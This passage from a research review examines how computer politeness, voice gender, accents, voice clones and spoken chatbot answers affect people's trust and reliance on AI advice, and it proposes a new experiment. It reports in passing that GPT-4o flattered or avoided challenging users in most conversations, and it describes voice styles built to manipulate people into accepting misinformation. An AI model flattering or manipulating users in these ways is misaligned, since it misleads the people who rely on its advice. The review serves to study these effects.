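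Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers share data through the cloud, and so may have been polite on both computers. Both of her groups gave ratings like those of the polite group in the original study, which is consistent with this explanation, but also with both groups honestly thinking the tutor was fairly good. The original study had another group who gave their ratings on paper, which no computer could read. Heyselaar left this group out because using paper might itself change the answers, but including it would have helped to test the cloud explanation.

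An experiment at the University of Würzburg had already tried the test with smartphones. A phone taught 108 people facts about Canada and praised itself, and they then rated it on that phone, on another unfamiliar phone or on their own. Ratings on the tutoring phone and the other unfamiliar phone did not differ detectably (p = 0.82), although this comparison is the closest to the original test. Ratings were lower only when people used their own phones. The gap came mainly from people who felt close to their phones. They gave the tutor 5.60 out of 10, compared with 7.86 from people who rated it on the tutoring phone.

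The researchers read this as politeness towards phones, and Gambino and colleagues count it as support for the theory. The result could equally reflect loyalty to one's own phone, which would still be a social response, or a habit of answering more frankly on a familiar device. Whichever explanation is right, the study did not reproduce the original finding.

### Male and female voices

In 1997, Nass, Moon and Green tested whether people also apply gender stereotypes to computers. Forty people took lessons from computers whose only sign of gender was a male or female voice. They rated the female-voiced computer as more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and the male-voiced one as more knowledgeable about computers.

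A team at the University of California, Davis, recently updated this experiment with 85 students, an app-style tutor and four of Amazon's synthetic voices. Each student learned about relationships from one voice and about technology from another, one male and one female, while the words also appeared on the screen. The gender of the voice made no detectable difference to what students remembered or how they rated the tutor. Students remembered the facts equally well from Spanish-accented and American voices, but rated the Spanish-accented ones as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful.

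These results are consistent with the theory. If people apply whatever stereotypes they hold, students who no longer hold one about gender but still hold one about accents should respond this way. The accent result is also a clear case of poor calibration, because the facts were the same in both accents.

*The Sound of Persuasion*, a much larger experiment at Brigham Young University, comes closer than ratings of knowledge to showing whether people change their minds. AI agents held phone conversations with 4,300 people and tried to change their views on a political topic. The researchers gave every agent the same prompt and randomly assigned it a male or a female voice. Overall, the gender of the voice did not affect persuasion. However, female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, while male voices were not.

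With so many participants, the lack of an overall difference suggests that designers can't make a spoken adviser more persuasive in general by choosing a man's or a woman's voice, though the choice may weaken particular messages. If such a message is good advice, listeners will under-rely on it. The experiment had no text group, so it can't show whether speech itself persuades. According to *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), evidence comparing voice agents with text agents is still sparse.

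A voice can also affect advice indirectly, through the personality designers give the agent to go with it. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent for managing events that had a male voice until a stakeholder asked for a female alternative. If only the voice differed, users would be choosing by gender alone. If the designers also made the female agent warmer, they would build in a stereotype and might make its answers worse, because training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

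### Whether the response fades with familiarity

Heyselaar thinks that people respond socially to machines only while the technology is new. The students of the early 1990s used computers for e-mail and word processing, and had rarely seen one behave socially. She cites research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage disappeared after three weeks. In another study, people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable and believable each time.

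Her replication can't establish this, because it differs from the original in country and generation as well as in people's familiarity with computers. The earlier studies she cites don't divide neatly by novelty either. People responded socially to a lost robot in 2016 but not to robots in 2021, and robots hardly became commonplace in between. Handheld digital assistants were still fairly new in 2002, when Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff found that people were not polite to them.

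In the original theory, people mindlessly apply their scripts for dealing with humans to machines. A script is a familiar sequence of behaviour, such as ordering a drink at a bar. Gambino and colleagues suggest that people with long experience of machines also learn scripts specific to machines, and apply these just as mindlessly. Someone used to a smart speaker might never say "please" to it, but act on its answer without thinking about it.

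These accounts make different predictions about talking AI:

- If Reeves and Nass are right, the social response should last however often people use an assistant.
- If Heyselaar is right, it should be strongest in new users and fade, though a strikingly better voice might revive it for a while.
- If Gambino and colleagues are right, it should turn into habits specific to machines, which could make people rely on them more or less.

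*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots are still new enough for the original theory to apply. The theory may no longer apply to robots, since *One size fits all?* reports that people treated them less considerately than they treat humans.

Long-term studies of people using machines have mixed results. Gambino and colleagues cite one in which children's social responses to robots declined, and another in which people came to trust a smartphone assistant over two months. Reliance may not change in step with people's social responses, because people who use an assistant for months also learn how often it is right. They could become less polite to it but rely on it more.

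### From politeness to following wrong advice

For the politeness that produces kind ratings to also make people follow bad advice, the social response would have to extend from the machine to what it recommends. People often thank someone warmly for advice and then ignore it. The response would also have to be strong enough to matter when something is at stake. The students risked nothing by being polite to a tutor, whereas people who follow wrong advice can lose money or harm their health.

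The effect of politeness on reliance would also have to last beyond the conversation. The psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished compliance, in which people go along with others to win approval or avoid rejection, from internalisation, in which they come to agree. Compliance may end when the conversation does, and most people act on advice later, when the assistant can't observe them.

Even a lasting social response need not harm discernment, since it should make people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice. If the rates of following each rose equally, accuracy would improve whenever more than half of the advice was right.

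According to Griffin's textbook chapter on the theory, Reeves and Nass had students rank items for surviving in a desert with help from one of two computers. Both gave the same help, but one displayed firm statements ("You should definitely rate the flashlight higher") and the other tentative suggestions. Students with dominant personalities liked the firm computer better, and submissive students liked the tentative one. Griffin reports how much the students liked the computer, but not whether they took its advice.

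Politeness matters more directly for how researchers measure trust. Reeves and Nass warn companies not to let the computer that demonstrates a product also collect the ratings, because people may give kinder ratings than their opinions warrant. The same caution applies to a voice assistant that asks whether its answer was helpful.

### Conforming to a machine's wrong answers

Experiments on conformity measure behaviour. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked participants to match the length of a line after several people working for him had given the same wrong answer. Participants gave that answer 37% of the time, and 75% did so at least once.

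Researchers have since replaced Asch's group with robots. *Trust Me on This One* (Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers, 2021) reviews these studies. In a 2014 experiment, people did not conform to robots when there was an objectively correct answer. But in a 2018 experiment, people played a game with no objectively correct answer and went along with a group of three robots in about a third of the rounds. The 2018 researchers concluded that people thought the robots might be better at the game. People who follow a machine for that reason are using it as a source of information and need not be acting out of politeness.

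Schreuter and colleagues tested an assistant without a body by giving 163 people an online quiz with 20 general-knowledge questions. After each answer, the assistant gave a hint as text, in a robotic voice or in the recorded voice of an actor, and people could then change their answer. The hints steered people towards another answer, offered vague information or just asked if they were sure, but none pointed to the right answer.

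| Assistant | People | Answers changed after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 55 | 19.4% |
| Robotic voice | 54 | 23.1% |
| Human voice | 54 | 30.0% |

Only the difference between the human voice and text was statistically significant. It was about half a standard deviation, roughly twice the effect that Gaiser and Utz found on credibility ratings.

The pattern agrees with Lombard and Xu's (2021) revision of the theory in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*. They class a human-sounding voice as a primary cue, strong enough to trigger a social response by itself, and a machine-sounding voice as a weaker, secondary cue. But a more human voice could also persuade people by making the assistant seem more capable. The actor also sometimes added "oh" and "uhm", which may have made the hints sound more like a person thinking than a machine reading.

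The 19.4% in the text group includes every changed answer, even changes to the right answer, so it doesn't measure how often people followed the hints. There was also no group without hints to show how often people change their minds when they see a question twice. The difference between the groups is therefore more informative than any one figure. The experiment can't show whether the human voice reduced discernment, because the assistant never gave a helpful hint.

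A machine's arguments can matter more than how it sounds. Jones and colleagues' chatbot argued with students at length and got most of them to switch answers using text alone, whereas Schreuter and colleagues' assistant gave only short hints.

The robotic voice in the quiz was Samantha, from Apple's 2018 Mac operating system. Its effect did not differ detectably from that of either text or the actor's voice, so the experiment does not show what effect a synthetic voice that sounds almost human would have.

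## Synthetic voices compared with human ones

The robotic voice in Schreuter and colleagues' quiz dates from 2018. Companies now sell software that can imitate a person's voice from a short recording, and listeners often mistake the copy, called a voice clone, for the real person.

A human-sounding voice could make people rely on a machine more because it is clearer, warmer or more confident than a poor voice, or because it makes them believe that a human is speaking. That belief doesn't depend only on the quality of the voice, since people can know that an excellent voice belongs to a machine, or accept a poor one as human because someone told them so. The words can also affect reliance, and studies that compare a human adviser with a chatbot often change the voice, the belief and the words together.

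### Telling a clone from a person

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested three groups of 50 people in Britain. Each group heard 40 people from a research database read a sentence, mixed with AI voices reading similar sentences. The first group heard generic AI voices, meaning the software invented a speaker of a given sex, age and accent. The second group heard clones of the 40 human speakers, each made from about four minutes of recordings. The third group heard both kinds of AI voice. The last column of the table averages the shares of human and AI voices that people classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

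| Group and AI voices | Human voices judged human | AI voices judged human | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, generic voices | 81% | 41% | 70% |
| Second group, clones | 62% | 58% | 52% |
| Third group, generic voices | 72% | 39% | 67% |
| Third group, clones | 72% | 70% | 51% |

Listeners could often pick out the generic voices but could hardly tell the clones from people. Psychologists usually measure this ability with a statistic called d′, which separates it from a general habit of answering "human":

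d′ = *z*(share of human voices judged human) − *z*(share of AI voices judged human)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and a d′ of zero means that people can't tell synthetic voices from human ones. For the second group, *z*(0.62) − *z*(0.58) is about 0.10, which matches the published figure. The published 2.93 for generic voices in the third group does not match the percentages, which give about 0.9.

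Convincing voice clones made listeners more likely to doubt real human voices. Every group heard the same human recordings, but people judged 81% of them human when the other voices were generic and only 62% when they were clones.

The clones did not sound more human than humans on average, although a few sounded more real than the speakers they copied. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings and regenerated AI sentences with obvious faults, which probably made the task harder.

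*Attractive synthetic voices* (Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri, 2025), a study from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, found a similar result with older software. In it, 75 Americans classified clips as human or synthetic. The clips came from four actors and four synthetic voices, all saying the same sentence in four emotional tones. Listeners classified 86% of the human clips correctly but only 55% of the synthetic ones, and did worst with synthetic voices that sounded angry. Each additional year of age lowered a listener's odds of a correct answer by about 5%. Before the classification task, 76% of participants said they had suspected that some voices came from a computer, but they did no better than the others. The synthetic voices date from December 2022, so the results are weak evidence about the best software now.

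Listeners may notice something wrong with a synthetic voice without concluding that it is fake. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 Americans acted as content moderators and marked the passages they thought were synthetic in 20 clips. They marked only 8.3% of the speech in fully synthetic clips. That figure overstates their failure, because someone who marked only one phrase had still noticed a problem. Still, they rated the quality of these clips more than a point lower than that of authentic ones on a five-point scale. Telling them that a clip came from a verified source made no reliable difference to either result.

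Gohsen, Libera and Kiesel (2026) tested 30 people and found that a light mental load did not generally impair their detection of fake voices, and that a second stimulus could even help. Practice seems to help only slightly. In an earlier study described by the science magazine Nautilus, people who first heard examples of fake voices improved by less than 4%.

### Voices that sound less human but more trustworthy

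Lavan and colleagues also asked the first two groups, before mentioning AI, to rate how trustworthy and dominant each voice sounded on scales from 0 to 100. The generic voices averaged 57.9 for trustworthiness, compared with 53.8 for the human ones, a small but statistically significant difference. The clones averaged 58.9, compared with 57.1 for the human voices they were tested against, a difference that chance could explain. Listeners rated both kinds of AI voice as more dominant than the human voices, and the gap was much wider for the generic ones.

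Listeners identified the generic voices as machines most easily, yet these were the only synthetic voices they found reliably more trustworthy than human ones. If sounding human made a voice more trustworthy, the clones should have had the larger advantage.

Bruder and colleagues found the opposite preference. Their listeners rated the human voices as more attractive than the synthetic ones (4.28 versus 3.45 out of 7) and were keener to interact with the human speakers. Differences between the human speakers in the two studies may explain much of the conflict. Bruder's were actors performing emotions, while Lavan's were young people reading sentences for a speech database, with breaths and hesitations removed from the recordings. A synthetic voice designed for narration could easily sound more assured than Lavan's speakers and duller than Bruder's.

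In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, 40 Chinese listeners also rated human voices higher than clones on most of 16 qualities, including emotional richness. They heard both confident and doubtful statements.

Average ratings also don't show how much listeners disagree. Bruder's participants gave a clip similar ratings when they heard it twice, but they agreed little with one another about which voices were attractive. A company could therefore gain more by letting each customer choose a voice, or by learning which one each customer likes, than by looking for a single best voice.

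### A partner who speaks in the participant's own voice

*Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2022) measured what people did with money at stake, whereas the studies above measured impressions. Its 1,118 American and Canadian participants first phoned a number and read a consent statement aloud. For some of them, software cloned their voice from the recording within minutes.

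Each participant then decided whether to join a game with a partner, which was in fact a computer. Some first heard or read a message from the partner, usually a promise to cooperate. The messages came from an older experiment in which people had written them to each other.

Eyal Zamir's 2024 review for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the payoffs in a later version. A participant who stayed out kept $1.25. If the participant joined, the partner could keep all the money or roll a die. After a roll, the participant got nothing on a one and $3.50 on any other number, an average of $2.92. If *r* is the chance that the partner rolls, joining pays better on average when

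2.92 × *r* > 1.25, that is, when *r* > 0.43

Economists call joining "trust", though it is a form of reliance.

The 2022 paper compares the groups with a statistical model. The shares below are calculated from that model's coefficients, the size of each group and the overall joining rate of 75.4%.

| Message from the partner | Participants | Share who joined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 | 68% |
| Spoken in a default male voice | 215 | 79% |
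| Written | 109 | 83% |
| Spoken in a clone of the participant's voice | 227 | 86% |

People joined significantly more often with the clone than with the default voice, but not significantly more often than with written text. The experiment therefore gives evidence about which synthetic voice to use, but not that a voice does better than text. It included no human voice. The default voice was always male, so for women it differed from their own in sex as well as identity.

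*Digital Lyrebirds*, the later version published in *Management Science*, avoids that problem by comparing the clone with randomly chosen voices. The clone again made people more willing to play, and its advantage grew with the clarity and quality of the audio.

Schanke and colleagues think the clone works because people like those who resemble them. In a follow-up with 666 people, they measured how much the partner's voice differed from the participant's in pitch and in small irregularities of the sound. Participants joined more often when the voices differed less. The researchers did not vary these features one by one, so they can't tell which of them mattered.

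Other studies also find an advantage for familiar-sounding voices. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, found that people trusted and liked voices similar to their own, but that average-sounding voices had no such advantage. In an interview for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun said that similarity in timbre, the character of a voice apart from its pitch, made speakers more persuasive even after her team controlled for gender and pitch. Her team had no recordings of investors on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so they measured how close each entrepreneur's voice was to the average voice instead. The finding by Jaggy and colleagues is a reason to doubt that closeness to the average can substitute for similarity to the listener.

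In the 2022 game, the computer always rolled the die if the participant joined, so joining was the better choice on average. Participants who trusted the clone were therefore right to do so. The game can't show whether people can tell trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones, because no partner ever broke a promise.

### The same recording labelled human or AI

Schanke and colleagues told some participants that their partner was an AI agent. About 75% joined whether or not they were told, and in *Digital Lyrebirds* the information did not detectably weaken the clone's effect. One explanation the researchers offer is that the voices, cloned from phone calls, sounded rough enough for people to guess without being told. Zamir adds that participants learned only that the partner was a bot. Learning that it was imitating their own voice might have put them on guard.

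Fan and Liu (2025), in *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, more cleanly separated the effect of what listeners believed about a voice's source from the effect of how it sounded. They told 26 people at a Chinese university that the voice messages they were about to hear came from a human, and told 27 others that the messages came from an AI. Both groups heard clips from the same set of eight, half human and half synthetic. The clips delivered requests, criticism or personal advice in an angry, happy, neutral or sad tone.

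People who believed the speaker was human trusted it 1.16 points more on a seven-point scale. They were also more willing to donate, and their willingness to follow the advice was 14.9 points higher out of 100. The tone of voice had no significant effect on following advice. Listeners in Fan and Liu's first study had rated the synthetic speech as clearly less natural than the human speech (about 4.0 against 5.5 out of 7), so a label can evidently influence people even when some of the voices sound a little artificial.

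The sample was small, and participants only said what they would do. Fan and Liu did not report whether the synthetic clips did worse than the human ones under the same label, although their design could have tested this. That comparison would have shown the effect of voice quality when people's beliefs were the same.

Real behaviour has moved in the same direction. Schanke and colleagues describe a 2019 field experiment in which a Chinese loan company's chatbot phoned customers to offer renewals. Telling customers that the caller was a machine cut renewals by as much as 79.7%. The game may have produced a different result because it offered a simple bet on one promise, while the response to a sales call or donation request depends more on what the listener thinks of the caller.

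A voice can be even more persuasive when listeners believe a particular person is speaking. Nautilus reports that a man told a California woman, Deborah Del Mastro, that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played a recording of the daughter's panicked voice. She wired $5,400 before discovering that her daughter was at work. The story was frightening in itself, so the voice was only part of what persuaded her.

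### Tone, pitch, pace and accent

The largest effects come from changing how a synthetic voice speaks. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave female voices five manipulative styles: authoritative, overly friendly, emotional, urgent and hesitant. The voices spoke Mandarin, in which pitch also distinguishes words. The 36 participants in the main study used the voices to shop and get answers to questions.

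An authoritative voice increased how often people chose the option it promoted from 22.7% to 77.3% in question-answering, and from 2.9% to 61.7% in shopping. The paper reports the second change as a 2,027.6% increase, which is so large mainly because hardly anyone chose the option to begin with. In percentage points, the two effects are similar (55 and 59). The question-answering result is evidence of over-reliance because the manipulation aimed to make people accept misinformation, though the authoritative voice might also have made people accept true answers more often.

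These effects are far larger than the roughly seven-point difference between the clone and the default voice in the money game. One likely reason is that participants were choosing between options, so an authoritative delivery could make one option stand out. An assistant that sounds equally authoritative about everything would lose that contrast. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only 36 participants.

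Friendly and emotional voices often worked best at moderate intensity, and exaggerated urgency could make people resist. Participants preferred an authoritative voice for questions and a more emotional one for shopping. They often did not notice the manipulation.

Emphasis can also make a voice more persuasive. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), 212 people discussed a camera with an agent that recommended it. When the agent's voice matched its rhythm and stress to what the user already knew, people liked the brand more than when they read the agent's messages. This was partly because the voice seemed human, but people may also find speech easier to follow when it stresses the new information. Liking a brand more doesn't mean that people would buy the camera.

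In *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024) treated the quality of a synthetic voice as a possible dark pattern, a design that steers people against their own interests. They found that a voice influenced people's choices more when listeners considered it engaging, easy to understand and suited to the subject. A voice can have all these qualities and still sound like a machine.

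The evidence on individual features is thinner:

- **Pitch:** Schanke and colleagues combined it with three other measures, so its own effect is unknown.
- **Pace:** Stokes and colleagues' salting experiment did not isolate the effect of speaking more slowly.
- **Emotional tone:** Bruder's listeners preferred happy-sounding voices, human or synthetic, to sad and angry ones, but in Fan and Liu's study emotion did not change how willing people were to follow advice.
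- **Accent:** Lavan's British listeners thought British voices sounded more real and more human than American ones. The California students who rated Spanish-accented tutors as less competent were also responding to accent, but in judging ability.
- **Small irregularities:** Fan and Liu found that clips sounded more natural when they had more jitter and shimmer, tiny variations in pitch and loudness. These correlations were strong (0.73 and 0.76), but the researchers did not add the irregularities to a smooth voice to see whether it became more natural or more persuasive.

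### Whether the human voice still has an advantage

Older studies consistently favoured human voices. Bruder and colleagues cite experiments from 1999 to 2022 in which listeners rated earlier synthetic voices less favourably than human ones, and others going back to 1982 in which synthetic voices took more effort to understand. Clearer synthetic speech has removed much of that extra effort. Whether listeners rate synthetic voices lower now depends on which human and synthetic voices a researcher compares, as the conflicting ratings from Lavan's and Bruder's listeners suggest.

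The advantage of human voices was never as well established for behaviour. The experiments by Schreuter, Park, Mariadassou and their colleagues did not clearly show that people follow a human voice more than a synthetic one, and none compared a person's voice with a clone of that voice.

A clean test would have a person and a clone of that person's voice give the same right and wrong advice, and would tell half of each voice's listeners that the speaker was human. This would separate the effect of how the voice sounds from the effect of believing it is human, and show whether either affects discernment. *Do You Trust Your Own Voice?*, a registered experiment, does part of this by comparing authentic and artificial voice messages in a trust game, though it tests promises rather than advice.

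Of the advantages a human speaker might have, the listener's belief that the speaker is human currently has the best evidence. A machine with a cloned voice can gain this advantage if people mistake it for a person. Human speakers can also be mistaken for machines, as Lavan's second group judged 38% of the real people to be. A nurse or bank employee who phones with good advice may therefore meet some of the distrust that people show towards AI, and in that case better clones would lead people to rely too little on humans.

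## Chatbot answers with a voice added

Many chatbots can now read an answer aloud while its text stays on the screen. If the added voice makes people believe the answer more, strain on memory is unlikely to be the reason, because they can reread the text.

### Twenty fixed questions

A 2024 Google study, *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested this with 2,165 American adults who had all used voice technology before. Michelle Cohn and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of four versions of a simulated chatbot. Two versions gave their answers only as text, and the other two also spoke them in a synthetic female voice. In each pair, one version began its answers with "Here's what I found" and the other with "Here's what the system found".

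Participants clicked a button to ask 20 fixed questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking, such as whether cancer is hereditary and how much a dash of salt is. The answers were the same in all four versions except for the opening words. After each answer, people rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and whether they would check it against other sources. At the end, they rated how trustworthy and human the system seemed.

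| What people rated | Effect of adding the voice | Effect of "I" instead of "the system" |
|---|---|---|
| How human the system seemed | Higher (p < 0.001) | No detectable difference |
| Accuracy of each answer | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher for medication, lower for careers |
| Trustworthiness of the system | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Risk if the answer were wrong | No detectable difference (p = 0.26) | Lower for medication, higher for careers |
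| Intention to check the answer | No detectable difference (p = 0.46) | No detectable difference (p = 0.49) |

The voice had small effects. The test statistic for how human the system seemed implies a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. The statistical model implies that a typical person would call 38% of the answers "completely accurate" with the voice and 33% without it.

The evidence on accuracy is also weaker than the published figures suggest. They put the effect 23 standard errors from zero, with a standard error of 0.0042. But some people rated much more generously than others, with a variance of 2.44 between people in the model. With 2,165 people, that variation alone gives a standard error of about

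√(2.44 / 2,165) ≈ 0.034

The same formula gives the published standard errors for risk and checking, so the published one for accuracy was probably miscalculated. With the larger standard error, the effect is still significant, at a little under three standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.005), but the differences in accuracy ratings between topics and between "I" and "the system" are less certain.

The risk question was about how bad an error would be, which depends mostly on the topic, so there was little reason to expect a voice to change the answer. The checking question covered only what people intended to do. Given the margin of error, the voice could have lowered the odds of checking by about 20% or raised them by about 10%, so people may have been less inclined to check the answers they found more believable.

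People who found the system more human also rated it as more trustworthy. This link is partly a result of the measure itself, because one of its five items was whether the system seemed competent. Cohn and colleagues did not find that the voice itself made the system seem more trustworthy overall.

The experiment shows that the voice increased belief, but not whether it made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because no condition compared the two. If all the answers were right, the voice brought people's ratings closer to the truth. Gaiser and Utz did find that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but in their experiments speech replaced the text.

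Because the text was also on the screen, the result fits the idea that a voice persuades partly by making a machine seem like a person. But people with the voice both read and heard each answer, and repetition can make a statement seem truer. A group that saw each answer twice in writing would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Speaking with a live chatbot

Experiments with live chatbots let people ask their own questions, but these experiments are newer and smaller. In a 2026 experiment, Tessitore and colleagues had people use ChatGPT by text or by speech for story-based reasoning tasks, then answer nine questions. The speech group expressed more trust in technological systems in general, by 0.59 standard deviations (p = 0.019). The groups did not differ significantly in how truthful, useful or easy to use they found ChatGPT, or in how much they doubted its accuracy.

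With nine independent questions, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.019 by luck is about 16%. If the experiment had two equal groups, the total calculated from the published figures is about 65 people, too few to reliably detect an effect as small as the quarter of a standard deviation that Gaiser and Utz found. Tessitore and colleagues conclude that trust depends less on the channel than on the quality of the system, but their experiment is too small to show that the channel doesn't matter.

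In a pilot study by Shi and Xue (2026), *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, people used a chatbot to produce work that had to meet set requirements. Those who worked by voice produced significantly worse results than those who typed. They also gave the AI more fragmented instructions and thought less carefully about the task. The gap between their trust and the trust the AI deserved was wider too, but not significantly.

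Shi and Xue think people take the ease of speaking as a sign that they have thought the task through. This could well be true, but the worse results could also have a simpler cause. Speaking to a chatbot changes what people ask as well as how they receive the answer, and a vague request tends to get a poor reply. If the output got worse, the trust gap could widen even if people trusted the AI no more than before. To test reliance separately, researchers would have to give both groups equally good output and see which errors each group accepted.

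A live chatbot may also word its answers differently when it speaks. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when its style was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. The study varied the chatbot's style but not its voice, so chattier wording could account for part of any effect of a spoken assistant.

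### Persuasion by voice and by text

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 try to change people's opinions on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". People first rated their agreement from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the claim if the rating was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. One group could speak their replies and heard GPT-5's arguments in a synthetic voice, with a transcript on the screen.

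| Group | People | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Text, standard claims | 32 | More persuaded (p < 0.001) |
| Text, a decision from the person's own life | 106 | More persuaded (p < 0.001) |
| Speech with transcript, standard claims | 24 | More persuaded (p = 0.002) |
| Control, text chat on an unrelated topic | 9 | |

These results don't allow a comparison of speech with text. Moore and colleagues tested each group only against the nine people in the control group, and a smaller p-value for text doesn't mean that text persuaded people more. They also recruited some of the groups at different times and advise caution in comparing them. Comparing the groups of 24 and 32 people directly would reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. Because the speech group also had a transcript, that comparison would measure the effect of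 adding a voice to text, not of speech alone.

*The AI's Poker Face* is much larger but has no text group. Its 616 British participants rated feminism from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for up to 12 minutes, while the rest only recorded their own views. Compared with this second group, those who talked with the model moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when it argued for that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for the opposite. They also moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" when the researchers had given the model no position to defend.

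People found the conversations about equally persuasive whichever position the model took, although their opinions moved by different amounts. In *The AI's Poker Face*, the model flattered people or avoided challenging them in most conversations. People treated this way felt the model agreed with them and found it more persuasive, but they did not change their opinions more than others did. This is a reason to doubt that a pleasant spoken conversation makes people follow advice, though the researchers did not assign the flattery at random.

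The best evidence that AI can out-argue people comes from typed conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human experts who had prepared and had incentives to win. Speech could add to this advantage, but large studies cited in the paper suggest that any gain may be modest, since political messages persuaded people only slightly more as video than as text. Questions of opinion also can't show over-reliance, because they have no correct answer.

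### Four weeks of typing or talking to ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to type, to talk with a neutral, professional voice or a more expressive "engaging" one, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

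The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Emotional dependence means feeling distressed without the chatbot and feeling a need for it, which is different from relying on its advice. The trial did not test whether ChatGPT's answers were right or whether people acted on them.

After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, the researchers found slightly better outcomes with voice than with text. Emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.07 points lower for the neutral voice than for text and 0.11 lower for the engaging voice. These advantages shrank with heavier use. People who used the neutral voice for longer each day socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

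The adjustment for time makes the benefit hard to interpret. People typed for 4.4 minutes a day on average, but talked for 5.6 minutes with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Longer use went with more loneliness and dependence. If longer use causes these problems, a voice that keeps people talking does some harm that the adjustment hides. But lonely people may choose to talk for longer. The instructions that Fang and colleagues gave the two voice versions also changed what the chatbot said, not just how it sounded.

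Two other results come closer to advice. People asked the neutral voice for advice and suggestions more often than the engaging one, so a neutral voice may end up giving more advice that people could follow. Using data from the same trial, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. People who turn to a chatbot first will get more of its advice, good and bad, even if they are no more likely to follow each piece.

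### Acting on a wrong spoken answer

The nearest precedent for testing whether people act on wrong spoken answers predates today's chatbots. Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018), in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, gave 54 people medical problems to put to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant in their own words. In one problem, the person had a headache, a nut allergy and asthma, and was taking a blood thinner. Participants then reported what they would do, and a doctor and a pharmacist judged the worst harm those actions could cause.

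People decided on an action in only 168 of 394 tasks. Of these, 49 (29%) could have caused harm, including 27 (16%) that could have caused death. In at least 13 cases, the person had asked a complete question and the assistant gave wrong or partial information. In another case, the answer was correct but too long to take in by ear, so the listener acted on only part of it.

This shows that people will choose dangerous actions after using a voice assistant, but not that speech was the reason, because nobody got the same answers in text. The comparison between assistants doesn't settle it either. People said they were most likely to follow Siri, which often showed web pages on a screen, and least likely to follow Alexa, which only spoke. But they also felt that Siri understood them much better, which could explain the difference.

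No experiment published up to December 2026 seems to have given people both right and wrong answers from a live assistant, in both speech and text, and recorded what they did. In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) argues that developers of spoken health assistants should test whether patients understand what they hear and can act on it. Hussein presents this as an untested proposal.

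The missing experiment would use a live assistant and give it hidden instructions to include a plausible error in half of its answers. Researchers did this with written answers in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), and counted how much of the misinformation ended up in people's finished work. The assistant would write every answer first, and software would then deliver the same words to three groups:

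- **Text only:** This is the baseline.
- **Speech only:** The difference from text is the full effect of the channel.
- **Speech with text:** The difference from text is the effect of adding a voice, and the difference from speech only is the effect of being able to reread.

Participants would choose between several actions, with a bonus for choosing the best one. They could look things up, and the researchers would record whether they did. Most participants should learn only at the end whether they chose correctly, because, as Jones and colleagues point out, people outside the laboratory seldom get clear feedback on advice. Another group could get feedback after each choice, to test whether listeners learn to spot a bad adviser more slowly than readers do.

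The analysis would separate the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) did this with a text chatbot and found that people who trusted it more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

The experiment would need far more people than the recent studies of live chatbots had in each group. Suppose that each person gets six right and six wrong answers, with F_right around 0.75 and F_wrong around 0.45. Chance alone then gives one person's discernment a variance of

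(0.75 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 6 ≈ 0.0725

A common rule of thumb is that a study needs 16 × variance / *d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between them. By this rule, detecting a loss of discernment of 0.10 takes about 116 people per group, and detecting a loss of 0.05 takes about 464. The real numbers would be higher because people also differ in how much they know.

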